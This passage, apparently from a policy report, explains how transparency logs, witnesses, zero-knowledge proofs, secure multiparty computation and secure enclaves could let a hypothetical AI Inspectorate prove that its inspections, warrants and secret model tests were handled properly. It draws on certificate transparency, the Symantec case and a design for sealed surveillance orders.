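Take a log with eight entries, e1 to e8. The operator hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on up to h78. The four results pair off again into h1234 and h5678, and those two give a single hash called the root. The layout is that of a knockout tournament with eight players. In symbols, with H for the hash function and ‖ for "followed by",

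h3 = H(0 ‖ e3) and h34 = H(1 ‖ h3 ‖ h4).

The 0 marks an entry and the 1 marks a pair, so nobody can pass off a joined pair of hashes as an entry. Changing one letter of e3 changes h3, h34, h1234 and the root.

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed tree head commits the operator to the whole list as it stood at that moment.

Suppose a developer holds a copy of e3 and wants to know whether it is in the log. The developer needs the hashes h4, h12 and h5678 from the operator. It hashes e3 to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result matches the signed root, e3 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing about the other seven entries except hashes.

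Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 200 entries, the proof needs at most 8 hashes, because 200 is less than 2^8. At 32 bytes each, 8 hashes take up 256 bytes. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, which is about the size of a hundred words of plain text.

A consistency proof compares two tree heads. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was the hash of h1234 joined with h56. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. An auditor combines the first two and should get Monday's root. She then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, joins that to h1234, and should get Tuesday's root. If the operator had rewritten e2 on Monday night, no three hashes would give both roots. If both roots match, the auditor knows that Tuesday's log is Monday's log with two entries added, and she has not read any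 of the entries.

In the 2013 design, a certificate appears in the tree some time after it is submitted. To avoid holding up the certificate authority, the operator immediately returns a signed receipt (a "signed certificate timestamp"), in which it promises to add the certificate within a fixed period. This period is called the maximum merge delay and is 24 hours by convention. The operator has not broken its promise if the certificate is still missing before the period ends.

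A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Maximum Merge Delay* complained that RFC 6962 doesn't make clear what the operator must have done by the deadline. The operator might only have to sign a tree head that includes the certificate, or it might also have to make the certificate available for anyone to read. The Inspectorate would need to settle this in its rules, since a signed tree head is not much use to a developer who can't get the inclusion proof.

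### Operators, monitors and browsers

Log operators store entries and sign tree heads. They check that a certificate comes from a recognised authority, but not whether the site's owner wanted it. Monitors download every new entry, check that the tree has only grown, and look for certificates that should not exist. Google can spot a false certificate for google.com because it knows which certificates it ordered, but a stranger reading the same entry could not.

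Browsers enforce certificate logging. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two different logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and the logs must have at least two separate operators among them. A certificate without these receipts fails Chrome's check. Chrome accepts a receipt in place of an inclusion proof, so it relies on the log operator's promise until someone checks that the certificate was logged. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement From CT Policy* describes how browser makers check receipts for certificates they have seen in use.

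In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Thawte, a brand of the American security company Symantec, had made it during an internal test. Symantec was then one of the largest certificate authorities. It investigated and reported 23 such test certificates, but Google's staff found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec then reported another 164 certificates for real domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, used the logs to find another batch of improperly issued certificates. That year the makers of Chrome and Firefox announced that they would withdraw trust in stages, and Symantec sold the business to its competitor DigiCert. By late 2018 Chrome rejected nearly all certificates signed by the old Symantec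 authorities.

Readers of the public logs corrected Symantec's own count twice, which no one could have done from its internal records. But they could only publish what they found. Symantec lost its business because browser makers were able and willing to make its certificates worthless. Google was an unusually powerful enforcer because it made the leading browser, had written the standard and ran several of the logs. This one case is therefore weak evidence that detection will matter elsewhere.

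Receipts also make it easier to stop trusting an authority without immediately breaking every site that uses its certificates. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Chrome sets a cut-off date for an authority but accepts its older certificates until they expire. Chrome uses the date on the receipt, which the log's operator signs, because an authority could backdate the certificate itself. Since 15 June 2026, the same policy has required authorities to log a near-final version of each certificate before they issue the real one. Before then, as DigiCert explains, they only had to log certificates intended for browsers such as Chrome, so others could exist without any public entry.

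### Showing different people different logs

An operator can cheat without rewriting any entry by keeping two trees. It shows the victims' browsers a tree with the false certificate and Google's monitors a tree without it. The operator only adds entries to each tree, so every inclusion and consistency proof is valid within that tree. Engineers call this a split view. The Inspectorate could do the same by showing the parliamentary committee a log with 12 suspension orders and the developers a log with 13.

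Laurie and colleagues point out that two conflicting tree heads with the same signature prove cheating, but someone has to compare the two. They wanted everyone who uses a log to exchange tree heads, a practice they called gossip, and left the details for a later document.

A more practical remedy is to use witnesses, independent parties that each remember the last tree head they saw from a log. When the operator presents a new tree head with a consistency proof, the witness checks that the new tree extends the old one and then adds its signature. Users accept only tree heads with enough witness signatures. Witnesses have little work to do because they store one tree head per log and never need the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* warns that, because they don't need the entries, witnesses cannot tell whether those entries are legitimate.

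How many signatures are enough depends on the number of witnesses. Suppose there are N witnesses and every tree head needs k signatures. Two conflicting versions need k each, so the two groups of signers must share at least

2k − N

witnesses, and each of these would have to break the rules by signing both versions. With two signatures out of three, at least one witness has to cheat. With three out of ten the formula gives −4, so two separate groups of three honest witnesses could sign two different logs without knowing it. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, sets out the repair for that case: monitors must regularly see signatures from at least eight of the ten, which leaves only two witnesses, too few to support a second version.

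If each of the Inspectorate's 8 states ran a witness and every tree head needed six signatures, a split view would require at least four witnesses to sign conflicting tree heads. The log could keep going with two witnesses offline, but any three states could stop it by refusing to sign. The developers and the committee would also have to accept signatures from the same list of witnesses. If each side chose its own list, the Inspectorate could show the witnesses on each list a different tree.

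### The logs in 2026

Most of the reported failures have been accidents. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its older logs needed 7 to 10 terabytes of database storage for every six months, and monitors that tried to read a whole log could overload them. A test log failed when it reached the database software's 16-tebibyte size limit. Several important logs, run by various operators, missed their merge deadlines, which can lead browsers to stop trusting a log.

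The replacement, called a static log, keeps the Merkle tree but stores it as ordinary files of 256 items each, which any web server can deliver. The operator also sends the receipt only after adding the submission to the tree, which removes the gap of up to 24 hours. Google Chrome's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* still sets a maximum merge delay of one minute for the new logs.

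Let's Encrypt said it would stop adding to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. It now runs only static logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. Chrome had required at least one receipt from an older log as a safeguard. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed on behalf of the Chrome team to drop that rule, and the current policy no longer contains it. But in April 2026, Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* showed that Google's own certificate authority still used a mix of older logs.

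MerkleMap, a company that monitors certificates, criticized the move in *Static Certificate Transparency* and announced that it would not support the new format. Aas had put the cost of the Let's Encrypt logs at close to a million dollars a year, but MerkleMap thinks the database infrastructure should cost no more than $200,000, even on Amazon's cloud.

Static logs can also fail. In July 2025, Valenta withdrew a new set of logs from the internet company Cloudflare because files were missing from one of them (*Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, 2025). Andrew Ayer, the researcher from the Symantec case, had found the problem, and Chrome's staff had passed on his report. In March 2026, Cloudflare was still testing before it applied again, according to the mailing-list thread *Static CT Logs* (2026). It is reassuring that someone noticed, but less so that it was Ayer again, because a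 system that anyone can check may in practice rely on a few people.

Witnesses are further behind. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 small dedicated devices, but one Google team is responsible for all of them. An April 2026 copy of Transparency.dev's page about Google's witnesses listed machines for development and staging (final testing before real use) and said that the production version was still in preparation. IPng, another operator, described its production witness as under construction on its page *Certificate Transparency*. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds" of bugs and says that nobody gets paged if the machine goes down. *Introducing TesseraCT*, Transparency.dev's announcement of new software for certificate logs, named witnessing as a future feature. Parliaments should not rely on this network yet. The Inspectorate would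 have to recruit its own witnesses and pay for machines that someone looks after at night.

### Logs for other things

Valsorda advises people building a log for another purpose to study the Go Checksum Database rather than certificate logs. Go is a programming language whose users download thousands of shared packages. Google records the name, version and digest of every package version in one log, and the standard download tool checks an inclusion proof for each package. To serve one programmer a doctored version, Google would have to log that version's digest where everybody could find it. Google both makes the entries and runs the log, as the Inspectorate would.

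Others keep similar logs for Android system software, for the firmware of Linux computers and for signatures on open-source programs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple records the servers' software in a public append-only log. The phone sends its data only to a server that can show it is running software listed in the log. The IETF has a more general project, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). In its design, a company signs a statement about a product, an independent service logs it, and the company gets a receipt it can pass on to customers. An AI company could use this to log a test result for a model.

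### A log for the Inspectorate

All these logs are public, and the Inspectorate's documents are secret. It would therefore log commitments, which fix each document without revealing it. The jobs divide up like this:

| Job | Website certificates | The Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Make the entries | Certificate authorities | The Inspectorate |
| Run the log | Google, Let's Encrypt and others | The Inspectorate |
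| Countersign tree heads | Hardly anyone yet | One witness in each of the 8 states |
| Spot wrong entries | Site owners and monitoring services | Developers, for their own cases |
| Reject what is not in the log | Browsers | Developers at the door, and courts |

The last row is the hardest to arrange because the Inspectorate has no equivalent of a browser. A law could serve the same purpose by making a warrant invalid unless it is in the log.

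Suppose inspectors plan to visit a developer on 12 May. On 11 May the Inspectorate logs a commitment to the warrant and gets six witnesses to sign the new tree head. The inspectors arrive with the warrant, the random string used in the commitment, the inclusion proof and the signed tree head. The developer's security officer recomputes the commitment on a laptop, follows the hashes up to the root and checks the signatures. This takes seconds and needs no connection to the Inspectorate. If the check fails, the officer may lawfully turn the inspectors away. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a comparable system for websites, with public logging built into the certificate.

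Before leaving, the inspectors give the developer a signed receipt for their record of the visit. The Inspectorate then has 24 hours to log a commitment to that record, and the developer checks that the commitment appears in the log. The log gains 412 entries a year, two for each of 200 inspections and one for each of 12 suspension orders, so a proof needs at most nine hashes.

Developers must also be able to find entries about themselves that they were not told about, such as a record of an inspection that never happened. Putting a hash of the developer's name on each entry would make these easy to find, but anyone could hash the 20 names and see who was under inspection. Valsorda faced this problem with email addresses in a public directory of encryption keys. He used a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but whose result others can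 check. His design always gives the same address the same tag. With only 20 developers, this would still reveal too much, because people could link a run of identical tags to a company in the news that week. The Inspectorate could instead compute each tag from the developer's name and a running number, so that no two tags are alike, and give each developer a list of its own tags. Together, the 20 lists should account for every real entry in the log.

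Valsorda added the log, the hidden addresses and the witnesses to his directory in fewer than 500 lines of code. Keeping the log for long enough is harder than writing the software. Operators can close a certificate log once its certificates have expired, and McPherrin (2026), in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, announced this for the 2025 logs. Some of the Inspectorate's secrets may last for decades. When the Inspectorate starts a new log, it should enter the old log's final tree head in the new one and keep the old log readable. Valsorda took a retired log offline in January 2026, and Ayer asked him to bring it back so that monitoring software would not raise the alarm. Valsorda's *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* records that he did.

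The log strongly supports claim A, because once the witnesses have signed, nobody can change an entry without breaking the hash function or winning over enough witnesses. A committee that obtains a file years later can check that it hasn't changed since it was logged. But the log does not protect the files. If the Inspectorate shreds one, the commitment stays in the log and nobody can open it. Valsorda notes that losing the original data looks the same from outside as refusing to hand over something incriminating. The Inspectorate's rules should therefore treat a lost file as a violation, and a court could hold sealed copies.

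For claim E the log gives the developers' receipts something to disagree with. Take the earlier case of 210 inspections with only 200 in the log. If each of the ten missing visits left a receipt, and developers bothered to check receipts only 30 percent of the time, at least one omission would still come to light with a probability of

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97 percent.

This assumes that the checks are independent and that nobody chose the ten visits because the developers involved would keep quiet.

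### What gets past the log

Some events leave neither an entry in the record nor a receipt. For example, an inspector can telephone a chief executive and suggest that the company pause a training run for a while. The inspector shows no warrant, and the pause is not recorded as a thirteenth suspension order. The developer could complain, but its own word would be its only evidence.

The log also preserves false entries. If the Inspectorate records that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts when it succeeded in 7, the proofs will still correctly show that the entry hasn't changed. Google could spot the false certificates because it knew the truth about its own site, and it wanted them gone. A developer may also know its model's true score, but it has an incentive not to correct an error in its favor.

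The log also does not help against collusion. If an inspector and a developer both want to hide a visit, they can skip the entry and the receipt, leaving only outside evidence such as a building's entry records or an employee who discloses the visit.

An inclusion proof also shows only that an entry exists, not whether a later entry reversed it. Valsorda lists this as an open limitation of his own system. A developer could show investors proof that the Inspectorate had lifted a suspension, but leave out the entry that reimposed it a week later. Valsorda and others are working on an index that can prove which entry is the latest, and it was due before the end of 2026. The Inspectorate's log is small enough for an investor to download whole, but the investor would still need the developer's list of tags to know which entries to look at.

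The timing of entries can also reveal what the commitments hide. If a new entry appears on the evening of 11 May, all 20 developers know that one of them may be inspected the next day, and they can hide problems beforehand. To prevent this, the Inspectorate could publish exactly ten entries every midnight, filling unused places with dummies that look the same as real entries. That would make 3,650 entries a year and lengthen the proofs to at most 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, which is still small. However, urgent inspections would have to wait until midnight, and that delay might be a serious problem. The Inspectorate could also hide a thirteenth suspension order among the dummies and later claim it was one of them, so it would have to open every dummy afterwards or otherwise prove that each one was a dummy.

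## Proving that rules were followed without opening the files

The log fixes the contents of each Inspectorate document without revealing them, but it can't show that two hidden documents agree with each other. Claim B depends on such agreement, because every inspection is supposed to match an earlier warrant. The Inspectorate could show that the files match by opening them all, but that would expose trade secrets and current investigations. A zero-knowledge proof lets it show the match without opening the files.

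The computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described such proofs in 1985. According to *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022), most people regarded them as theory until recently. Then cryptocurrencies such as Zcash began using them to hide the details of payments on a public ledger.

### Showing that two hidden entries match

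Suppose a warrant names a file, and the inspection record names the file the inspectors opened. The log contains a commitment to each document. The Inspectorate wants to show that both documents name the same file without revealing which file it is.

The arithmetic is easiest with a Pedersen commitment, which uses powers of numbers in place of a hash function. Everyone agrees on two public numbers, g and h, chosen so that nobody knows how to write one as a power of the other. To commit to file number m, the Inspectorate draws a random number r and publishes

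c1 = g^m h^r,

keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. For the second document, with file number n and random number u, it publishes c2 = g^n h^u. Anyone can divide one commitment by the other. If m and n are equal, the powers of g cancel and leave

q = c1 / c2 = h^d, where d = r − u.

If the files differ, a power of g remains, and the Inspectorate has no way to write q as a power of h. The Inspectorate can therefore prove that the files are the same by proving that it knows a number d for which h^d = q.

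The Inspectorate proves this in rounds. In each round, it draws a new random number k and sends the checker t = h^k. The checker then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks for k and checks that h^k = t. If it lands tails, she asks for s = k + d and checks that h^s = t × q.

Two of the three properties cryptographers require of such a procedure are completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover always passes, which holds here because h^(k+d) equals h^k times h^d. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim almost always fails. Anyone who could answer both heads and tails would know k and k + d, and therefore d. A cheating prover can prepare for only one of the two, so it fails half the time and has about one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds.

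Zero knowledge means that the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. She sees either k or k + d but never both, and each looks like a random number. She could have written a convincing record by herself, by picking s first and then computing t = h^s / q, so the exchange can't have taught her anything about d.

For the same reason, the record convinces only the person who tossed the coins. To post a proof in a public log, the prover replaces the coin tosses with digits from a hash of its own messages, because it cannot control what those digits will be. A cheating prover could still try different messages until the digits happened to suit it, so the proof needs well over a hundred rounds, or a single round in which a very large random number replaces the coin.

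Proving more complicated claims requires writing the rule as a circuit, which here means a long list of additions and multiplications that returns yes or no. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that the prover knows secret inputs for which the circuit returns yes. Cryptographers call it an "argument" because a cheat with unlimited computing power could fake one.

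### Adding up figures that nobody shares

In that example, one party held all the secrets. Now suppose that the eight states' national offices issue suspension orders themselves. They hold 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 orders, and they want to publish the total without showing anyone their own figures. They can do this with secure multiparty computation. Its simplest form uses secret sharing, in which each office splits its figure into random parts that are useless on their own.

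Three servers with separate operators do the adding, and all sums are reduced to their remainders after division by 100. The office with 5 orders draws two shares at random, 61 and 88, then picks 56 as the third because the three add up to 205, which leaves a remainder of 5. It sends one share to each server, and the other offices do the same with their own counts.

| Office | Orders | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
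|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 61 | 88 | 56 |
| B | 3 | 17 | 42 | 44 |
| C | 2 | 90 | 35 | 77 |
| D | 1 | 8 | 69 | 24 |
| E | 1 | 53 | 12 | 36 |
| F | 0 | 74 | 95 | 31 |
| G | 0 | 29 | 6 | 65 |
| H | 0 | 46 | 81 | 73 |
| Remainder of the column total | | 78 | 28 | 6 |

The servers publish 78, 28 and 6. These add up to 112, so the total is 12.

Server 1 received 61 from Office A, and would have been just as likely to receive 61 if the office had issued 50 orders. Two operators who pool their servers' shares still can't work out an office's count, because it could be any figure depending on the third share. All three operators together could work out every office's count, so the offices should choose operators who are unlikely to conspire.

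The published total itself reveals a little. Office A can subtract its own 5 orders and learn that the other seven offices issued 7 between them. Cryptography can't prevent this, because it follows from the total that everyone agreed to publish.

Counting the offices that issued more than two orders is much harder than adding up all the orders, even though only two offices did. Each server can add up its column alone, but no server has any office's whole figure. To check whether each office's figure exceeds two, the servers must therefore exchange disguised messages repeatedly.

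### Sealed surveillance orders

Frankle and colleagues combined these tools with a public log in their design for American surveillance orders. An agency that wants a suspect's emails asks a federal judge for an order and takes it to the company that holds the emails. The company can contest the order or hand over the data. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests, complained that courts forget many of the orders they seal, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Hardly anyone appeals, because the suspect doesn't know about the order, the company saves money by complying, and an agency that loses may not want to risk a bad precedent. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

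The 2018 design replaces his sheet of paper with entries in a public append-only ledger. When a judge signs an order, she posts a commitment to it, along with at least the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its request to the company and a proof that the request agrees with the order. The company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the request it received is the one on the ledger. It then posts a commitment to the data it supplied and a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.

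Anyone can check the proofs. When the seal expires, anyone can also ask the judge to open the order, and the public will know if she refuses.

To prove that its request matches the order, the agency needs the random string in the judge's commitment. The judge can write that string into the sealed order, which both of them hold.

The prototype can produce three kinds of proof. A proof of knowledge shows that whoever posted a commitment could open it, which stops people from posting meaningless strings. A proof of equality shows that two commitments have the same content, such as the email address in an order and the one in a request. This proof has to point to a particular order, so it may reveal which judge signed the order and when. To avoid this, the agency can use a membership proof, which shows only that its request matches one of many orders, such as all those from the past month.

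If hundreds of judges had to compute national statistics together, one judge going offline could halt the calculation. The design therefore uses the twelve regional appeal courts as servers. Each judge splits her figure into twelve shares, sends one to each appeal court and can then disconnect. If at least one of the twelve servers stays secure, nobody can reconstruct her figure. The courts can compute totals, such as the number of orders addressed to Google, or threshold counts, such as the number of courts that issued more than ten orders.

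Frankle and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information that a system like theirs releases. Commitments provide existential information, which shows that a document exists. Relational information shows how one action follows from another, as when a proof links a request to an order. Content is released through the statistics and through orders that judges unseal. Timing information is released along with the other three, since every entry has a date.

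Any of these can do harm. In a district with little crime, a gang might change its behaviour if it learned that a local judge had approved any surveillance. To avoid this, a judge could sign as an unnamed member of a group of courts, but the public would then learn less.

### What the tests measured

Each proof was 287 bytes. Checking a proof of knowledge or equality took a few milliseconds. Checking a membership proof took 40 milliseconds with 100 commitments on the list, 85 with 400, 243 with 700 and 338 with 1,000. Making a proof took longer, from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and the prover had to store a key file of up to several hundred megabytes.

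The twelve servers computed a total for 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds, not counting the time judges would need to send in their shares. Without the appeal courts, 300 judges computing together took nearly eight minutes. Threshold counts were far slower, and large ones took tens of minutes even on the twelve servers.

All of these tests ran on one computer with 16 processor cores. In the simulated computations, each court was a separate process, and the figures were random numbers in the hundreds. Real courthouses would have to send messages over a network, and their clerks would sometimes type the wrong number. Still, even if the real system were a hundred times slower, a total would take about half an hour, and the courts would publish such statistics only once or twice a year.

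### Secret laws and open procedures

In the surveillance design, the public knows the rule and only the cases are secret. In Goldwasser and Park's scheme, the rule is secret too, and an agency proves that a hidden record obeys it. The scheme also prevents back-dating and makes the agency account for deletions. In one variant, an organisation pays fees that depend on what its records contain, such as a charge for breaking a regulation, while the records stay private.

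A proof of this kind can show the public that the agency didn't invent the rule afterwards to fit the case, but not that the rule is worth having. The secret danger line has the same limit.

Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014) took a stricter view in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* sets out their openness principle in two parts. Any process that obtains or uses private information about people who are not under suspicion must be public and unclassified. A secret process may use only public information, and private information about suspects that investigators obtained with a warrant and through an open process.

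The 2014 title comes from an FBI search for bank robbers. Agents collected records of about 150,000 phones that had been near three banks at the times of the robberies and found one phone that was near all of them. They caught a robber, but they also got the numbers of about 150,000 bystanders, and there was no established procedure for showing what happened to those numbers.

In the proposed alternative, several agencies receive the phone numbers in encrypted form, and each holds one of the keys. They take turns re-encrypting the records until identical phone numbers have identical encrypted forms, then decrypt only the numbers that appear in every set. An agency that finds the overlap suspiciously large can stop the search by deleting its key. An early version took 116 minutes to process 150,000 records, and a later one took 10.5 minutes.

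The Inspectorate should follow the openness principle for its warrants, because the rules apply to all 20 developers, most of which will not be under suspicion. The danger line on a secret test is a better candidate for a hidden rule, but someone independent should still see it before anyone relies on proofs about it.

### From prototype to courtroom

In August 2018 MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory behind the surveillance design, announced that the team was exploring a partnership with federal judges to build a prototype for real use. Judge Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea "once this proof of concept becomes reality". This plan is not evidence that any court later used the system.

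Later work has also remained largely experimental. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a proof of concept for criminal trials in which police gathered evidence with secret software. The police want to keep the software hidden so that it stays effective, while defendants have a right to examine the evidence against them. According to Bamberger and colleagues, the US Defense Department was developing zero-knowledge proofs for information that needs the highest levels of secrecy. One of the department's research programmes also funded some of their work.

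In a 2018 mailing-list thread about Goldwasser and Park, Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, wrote scornfully that researchers with a neat idea have to invent a problem for it to solve or they can't publish it. That is a little unfair to the surveillance design, since Judge Smith had been complaining in print about sealed orders since 2009. But a government that wanted such a system for AI oversight would have to plan to turn a prototype into something that works every day.

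### Checking the Inspectorate's warrants

Claim B is that, for each of the 200 inspections, the warrant came first and the inspectors opened only files on its list (w < s and R ⊆ L in the earlier notation). The surveillance design transfers fairly directly. Whoever issues warrants replaces the judge and logs a commitment to each warrant. The Inspectorate replaces the agency and logs a commitment to each inspection record, with a proof. The developer replaces the company.

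The circuit reads both hidden documents and checks that every file in R is also in L. It can also check that the warrant is one of those already in the log when the inspection began. Nobody then has to trust the date written on the warrant, because the witnesses' signatures show when its commitment entered the log.

The proofs seem to need little storage or computing time. The 2018 tests used documents of up to 1,232 bytes, enough for a list of 38 file digests. They covered only proofs of knowledge, equality and membership, so a comparison of two lists would need new measurements. If its proofs were about as large and took about as long to check, a year's 200 proofs would take up 57 kilobytes, and a laptop could check them all in about 17 seconds. If only 197 were valid, a parliamentary committee would know to ask about the other three inspections.

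Hiding which warrant belongs to which inspection would let the Inspectorate use one warrant 200 times. Each proof should therefore include a tag computed from a secret number in the warrant. Two inspections under the same warrant would then have the same tag, so anyone could see that the warrant had been reused. Zcash uses this method to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

### When the overseer is the suspect

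The surveillance design relies on the courts to post every order. Frankle and colleagues call the courts "honest-but-curious", meaning that a court does what it should but might look at another court's secrets if it could. That may be a fair assumption about American judges, but we can't assume it of the Inspectorate, because its honesty is in question.

The proofs would work even if the Inspectorate's director issued the warrants and signed them carelessly, so the warrants should come from someone the Inspectorate can't appoint or dismiss, such as a court in the developer's country. That court might still approve applications without scrutiny. The log could include commitments to refused applications, which the surveillance design leaves out but could accommodate, so that the public would know how often the court refuses. If it never refuses, it may be careless, or the Inspectorate may apply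 only when it has a good case. Someone with access would have to read a sample of the applications to tell which.

The inspection records could also be false. If inspectors open 40 files and record only 30, the proof covers only those 30. Bamberger and colleagues point out that every zero-knowledge proof needs a separate guarantee that its data are the real data, and that the form this takes depends on the setting. They conclude that such proofs reduce the need for trust but don't remove it.

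For an inspection, the developer can provide that guarantee. Its computers record which files the inspectors opened, so the developer can check the inspectors' list against that record and sign the list if they match. The circuit then also checks the signature. A developer might refuse to sign just to make a lawful inspection look unlawful, so someone must be able to settle such disputes quickly.

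With an outside court and a developer's signature in place, the remaining ways to cheat look like this:

| What the Inspectorate might do | Would the proof expose it? | Who else could |
|---|---|---|
| Get the warrant after the visit | Yes | Nobody else needed |
| Open extra files and record them | Yes | Nobody else needed |
| Open extra files and leave them off the list | Only because the developer must sign | The developer |
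| Get a warrant that is far too broad | No | The court, or reviewers who read the warrant |
| Make a visit with no warrant and no record | No, since there is nothing to prove | The developer |
| Agree with the developer to falsify the list | No | Outsiders with other evidence, or a whistleblower |

False inputs are a problem for the joint total too. A dishonest server could report 26 instead of 28, and the published total would drop from 12 to 10. Pedersen commitments offer a neat check against this. If each of the eight offices has logged a commitment to its figure, anyone can multiply the eight together and should get

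c1 × c2 × … × c8 = g^12 h^r,

where r is the sum of the eight random numbers. The servers compute r from shares in the same way as the total and publish both. If a server has altered its result, the two sides will not match. But if Office A issued 5 orders and committed to 3, everything will match and the total will be wrong. The developers that received the two missing orders are then the likeliest to notice.

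### Rules that do not fit in a circuit

A circuit can check dates and lists, but not whether an inspection was proportionate. *On the Incommensurability of Laws and Technical Mechanisms* (Feigenbaum and Weitzner, 2018) examines disputes over copyright locks and over encryption. Both sides in each dispute appealed to the rule of law, but they drew selectively on different parts of it. An engineer who builds a proof system is likely to be selective too, picking the parts that can be written as exact rules.

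Researchers can sometimes turn a vague legal term into mathematics. European data protection law, for example, says that anonymous data must not allow anyone to "single out" a person, but doesn't define this precisely. In *SoK*, Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025) describe how Cohen and Nissim wrote an exact definition and used it to test k-anonymity, a common method that makes each person's record look the same as at least k − 1 others. Cohen and Nissim proved that k-anonymity does not always prevent singling out, contrary to an EU advisory body's claim that it eliminated the risk. The survey also describes a study that found the definition of "deep fake" in the EU's AI Act unclear when applied to ordinary photo editing.

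The Inspectorate could prove that the judge who signed each warrant had also signed written reasons before the visit, but it shouldn't claim to have proved that its inspections were proportionate. Someone would still have to read the reasons and decide whether they were sound, so the proportionality part of "lawful" belongs with claim F.

### Who makes the keys

Before anyone can use the SNARKs in the surveillance design, someone has to generate a pair of public keys for each circuit, one for making proofs and one for checking them. This step uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs of false statements, and outsiders can't distinguish the forgeries from real proofs.

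If the Inspectorate generated the keys alone, trusting its proofs would be little different from trusting its word. Several parties can instead generate the keys together by secure multiparty computation, and the keys are then sound if at least one party destroys its secret. Frankle and colleagues suggest the Supreme Court, the courts' administrative office and reputable parties from other branches of government as participants. Zcash generated its keys in a similar way, and critics worried about relying on one participant to be honest when so much money was at stake.

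The Inspectorate's eight states, its 20 developers and some of its critics could all take part. The more these parties distrust one another, the safer the keys will be. Newer proof systems need no such secret, though their proofs are usually much longer.

The mathematics can also be wrong. In 2019 the company behind Zcash disclosed a flaw in the published description of the proof system recommended in the surveillance design. The flaw would have let someone forge proofs and create counterfeit coins. It went unnoticed for several years before a cryptographer found it, even though many experts had examined the system and a great deal of money depended on it. Fewer people would probably examine a little-known proof system that an oversight body had of its own.

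### Parties that cheat together

The surveillance design gives agencies and companies a reason to watch each other. If an agency sends a company one request and logs another, the company can see the difference and may report it to avoid looking like an accomplice. To strengthen this check, the designers suggest adding a log entry in which the agency acknowledges the data it received and proves that they match the order.

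None of this helps if the inspector and the developer collude. The inspector might agree to overlook a dangerous experiment, and the developer might sign a list of files that leaves it out. The log would then contain a valid warrant, a signed list and a correct proof. Sending inspectors from two different states on each visit would make collusion harder, because a second person with a different employer would also have to keep quiet.

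## Repeating a secret test on a secret model

To confirm a test result (claim D), someone usually has to run the model again. Suppose the Inspectorate gave a model 400 secret questions about biological weapons, the model answered 31 correctly, and the Inspectorate announced that this was below the danger line of 60. A university laboratory wants to check this, but the developer will not hand over the weights and the Inspectorate will not show anyone the questions.

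Testers normally send their questions through the developer's own interface. Developers promise not to keep the questions, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, note that questions can still end up in later training data by accident. By their reading, a study by Xu and colleagues shows strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. They know of no developer that has given an outsider the weights of a leading model so that a test could stay secret.

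### How an enclave runs the test

A secure enclave lets both sides send their secrets to a computer whose operator should be unable to read them. It relies on a secret number that the manufacturer puts into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from this number, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

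When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. A common method folds each new digest into the previous result:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(layer)).

The final value, called the measurement, depends on every layer and on their order.

The laboratory then sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report, called the attestation, containing the measurement, the random number and a public key that the enclave created when it started. The random number shows that the report is new, not a replay. The public key prevents an impostor from passing on someone else's genuine report and collecting the secrets.

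A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Engineers solve this with reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and so the same measurement. If the operator has substituted a different program, a single honest person can expose the switch by rebuilding the published code and reporting that the measurements don't match.

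The developer and the Inspectorate each check the attestation for themselves. If it matches, the developer encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and the Inspectorate does the same with its questions. Either could instead upload an encrypted file in advance and release only the key at this point. While the program runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys afterwards. An operator who removed the memory chips would be unable to read the data on them.

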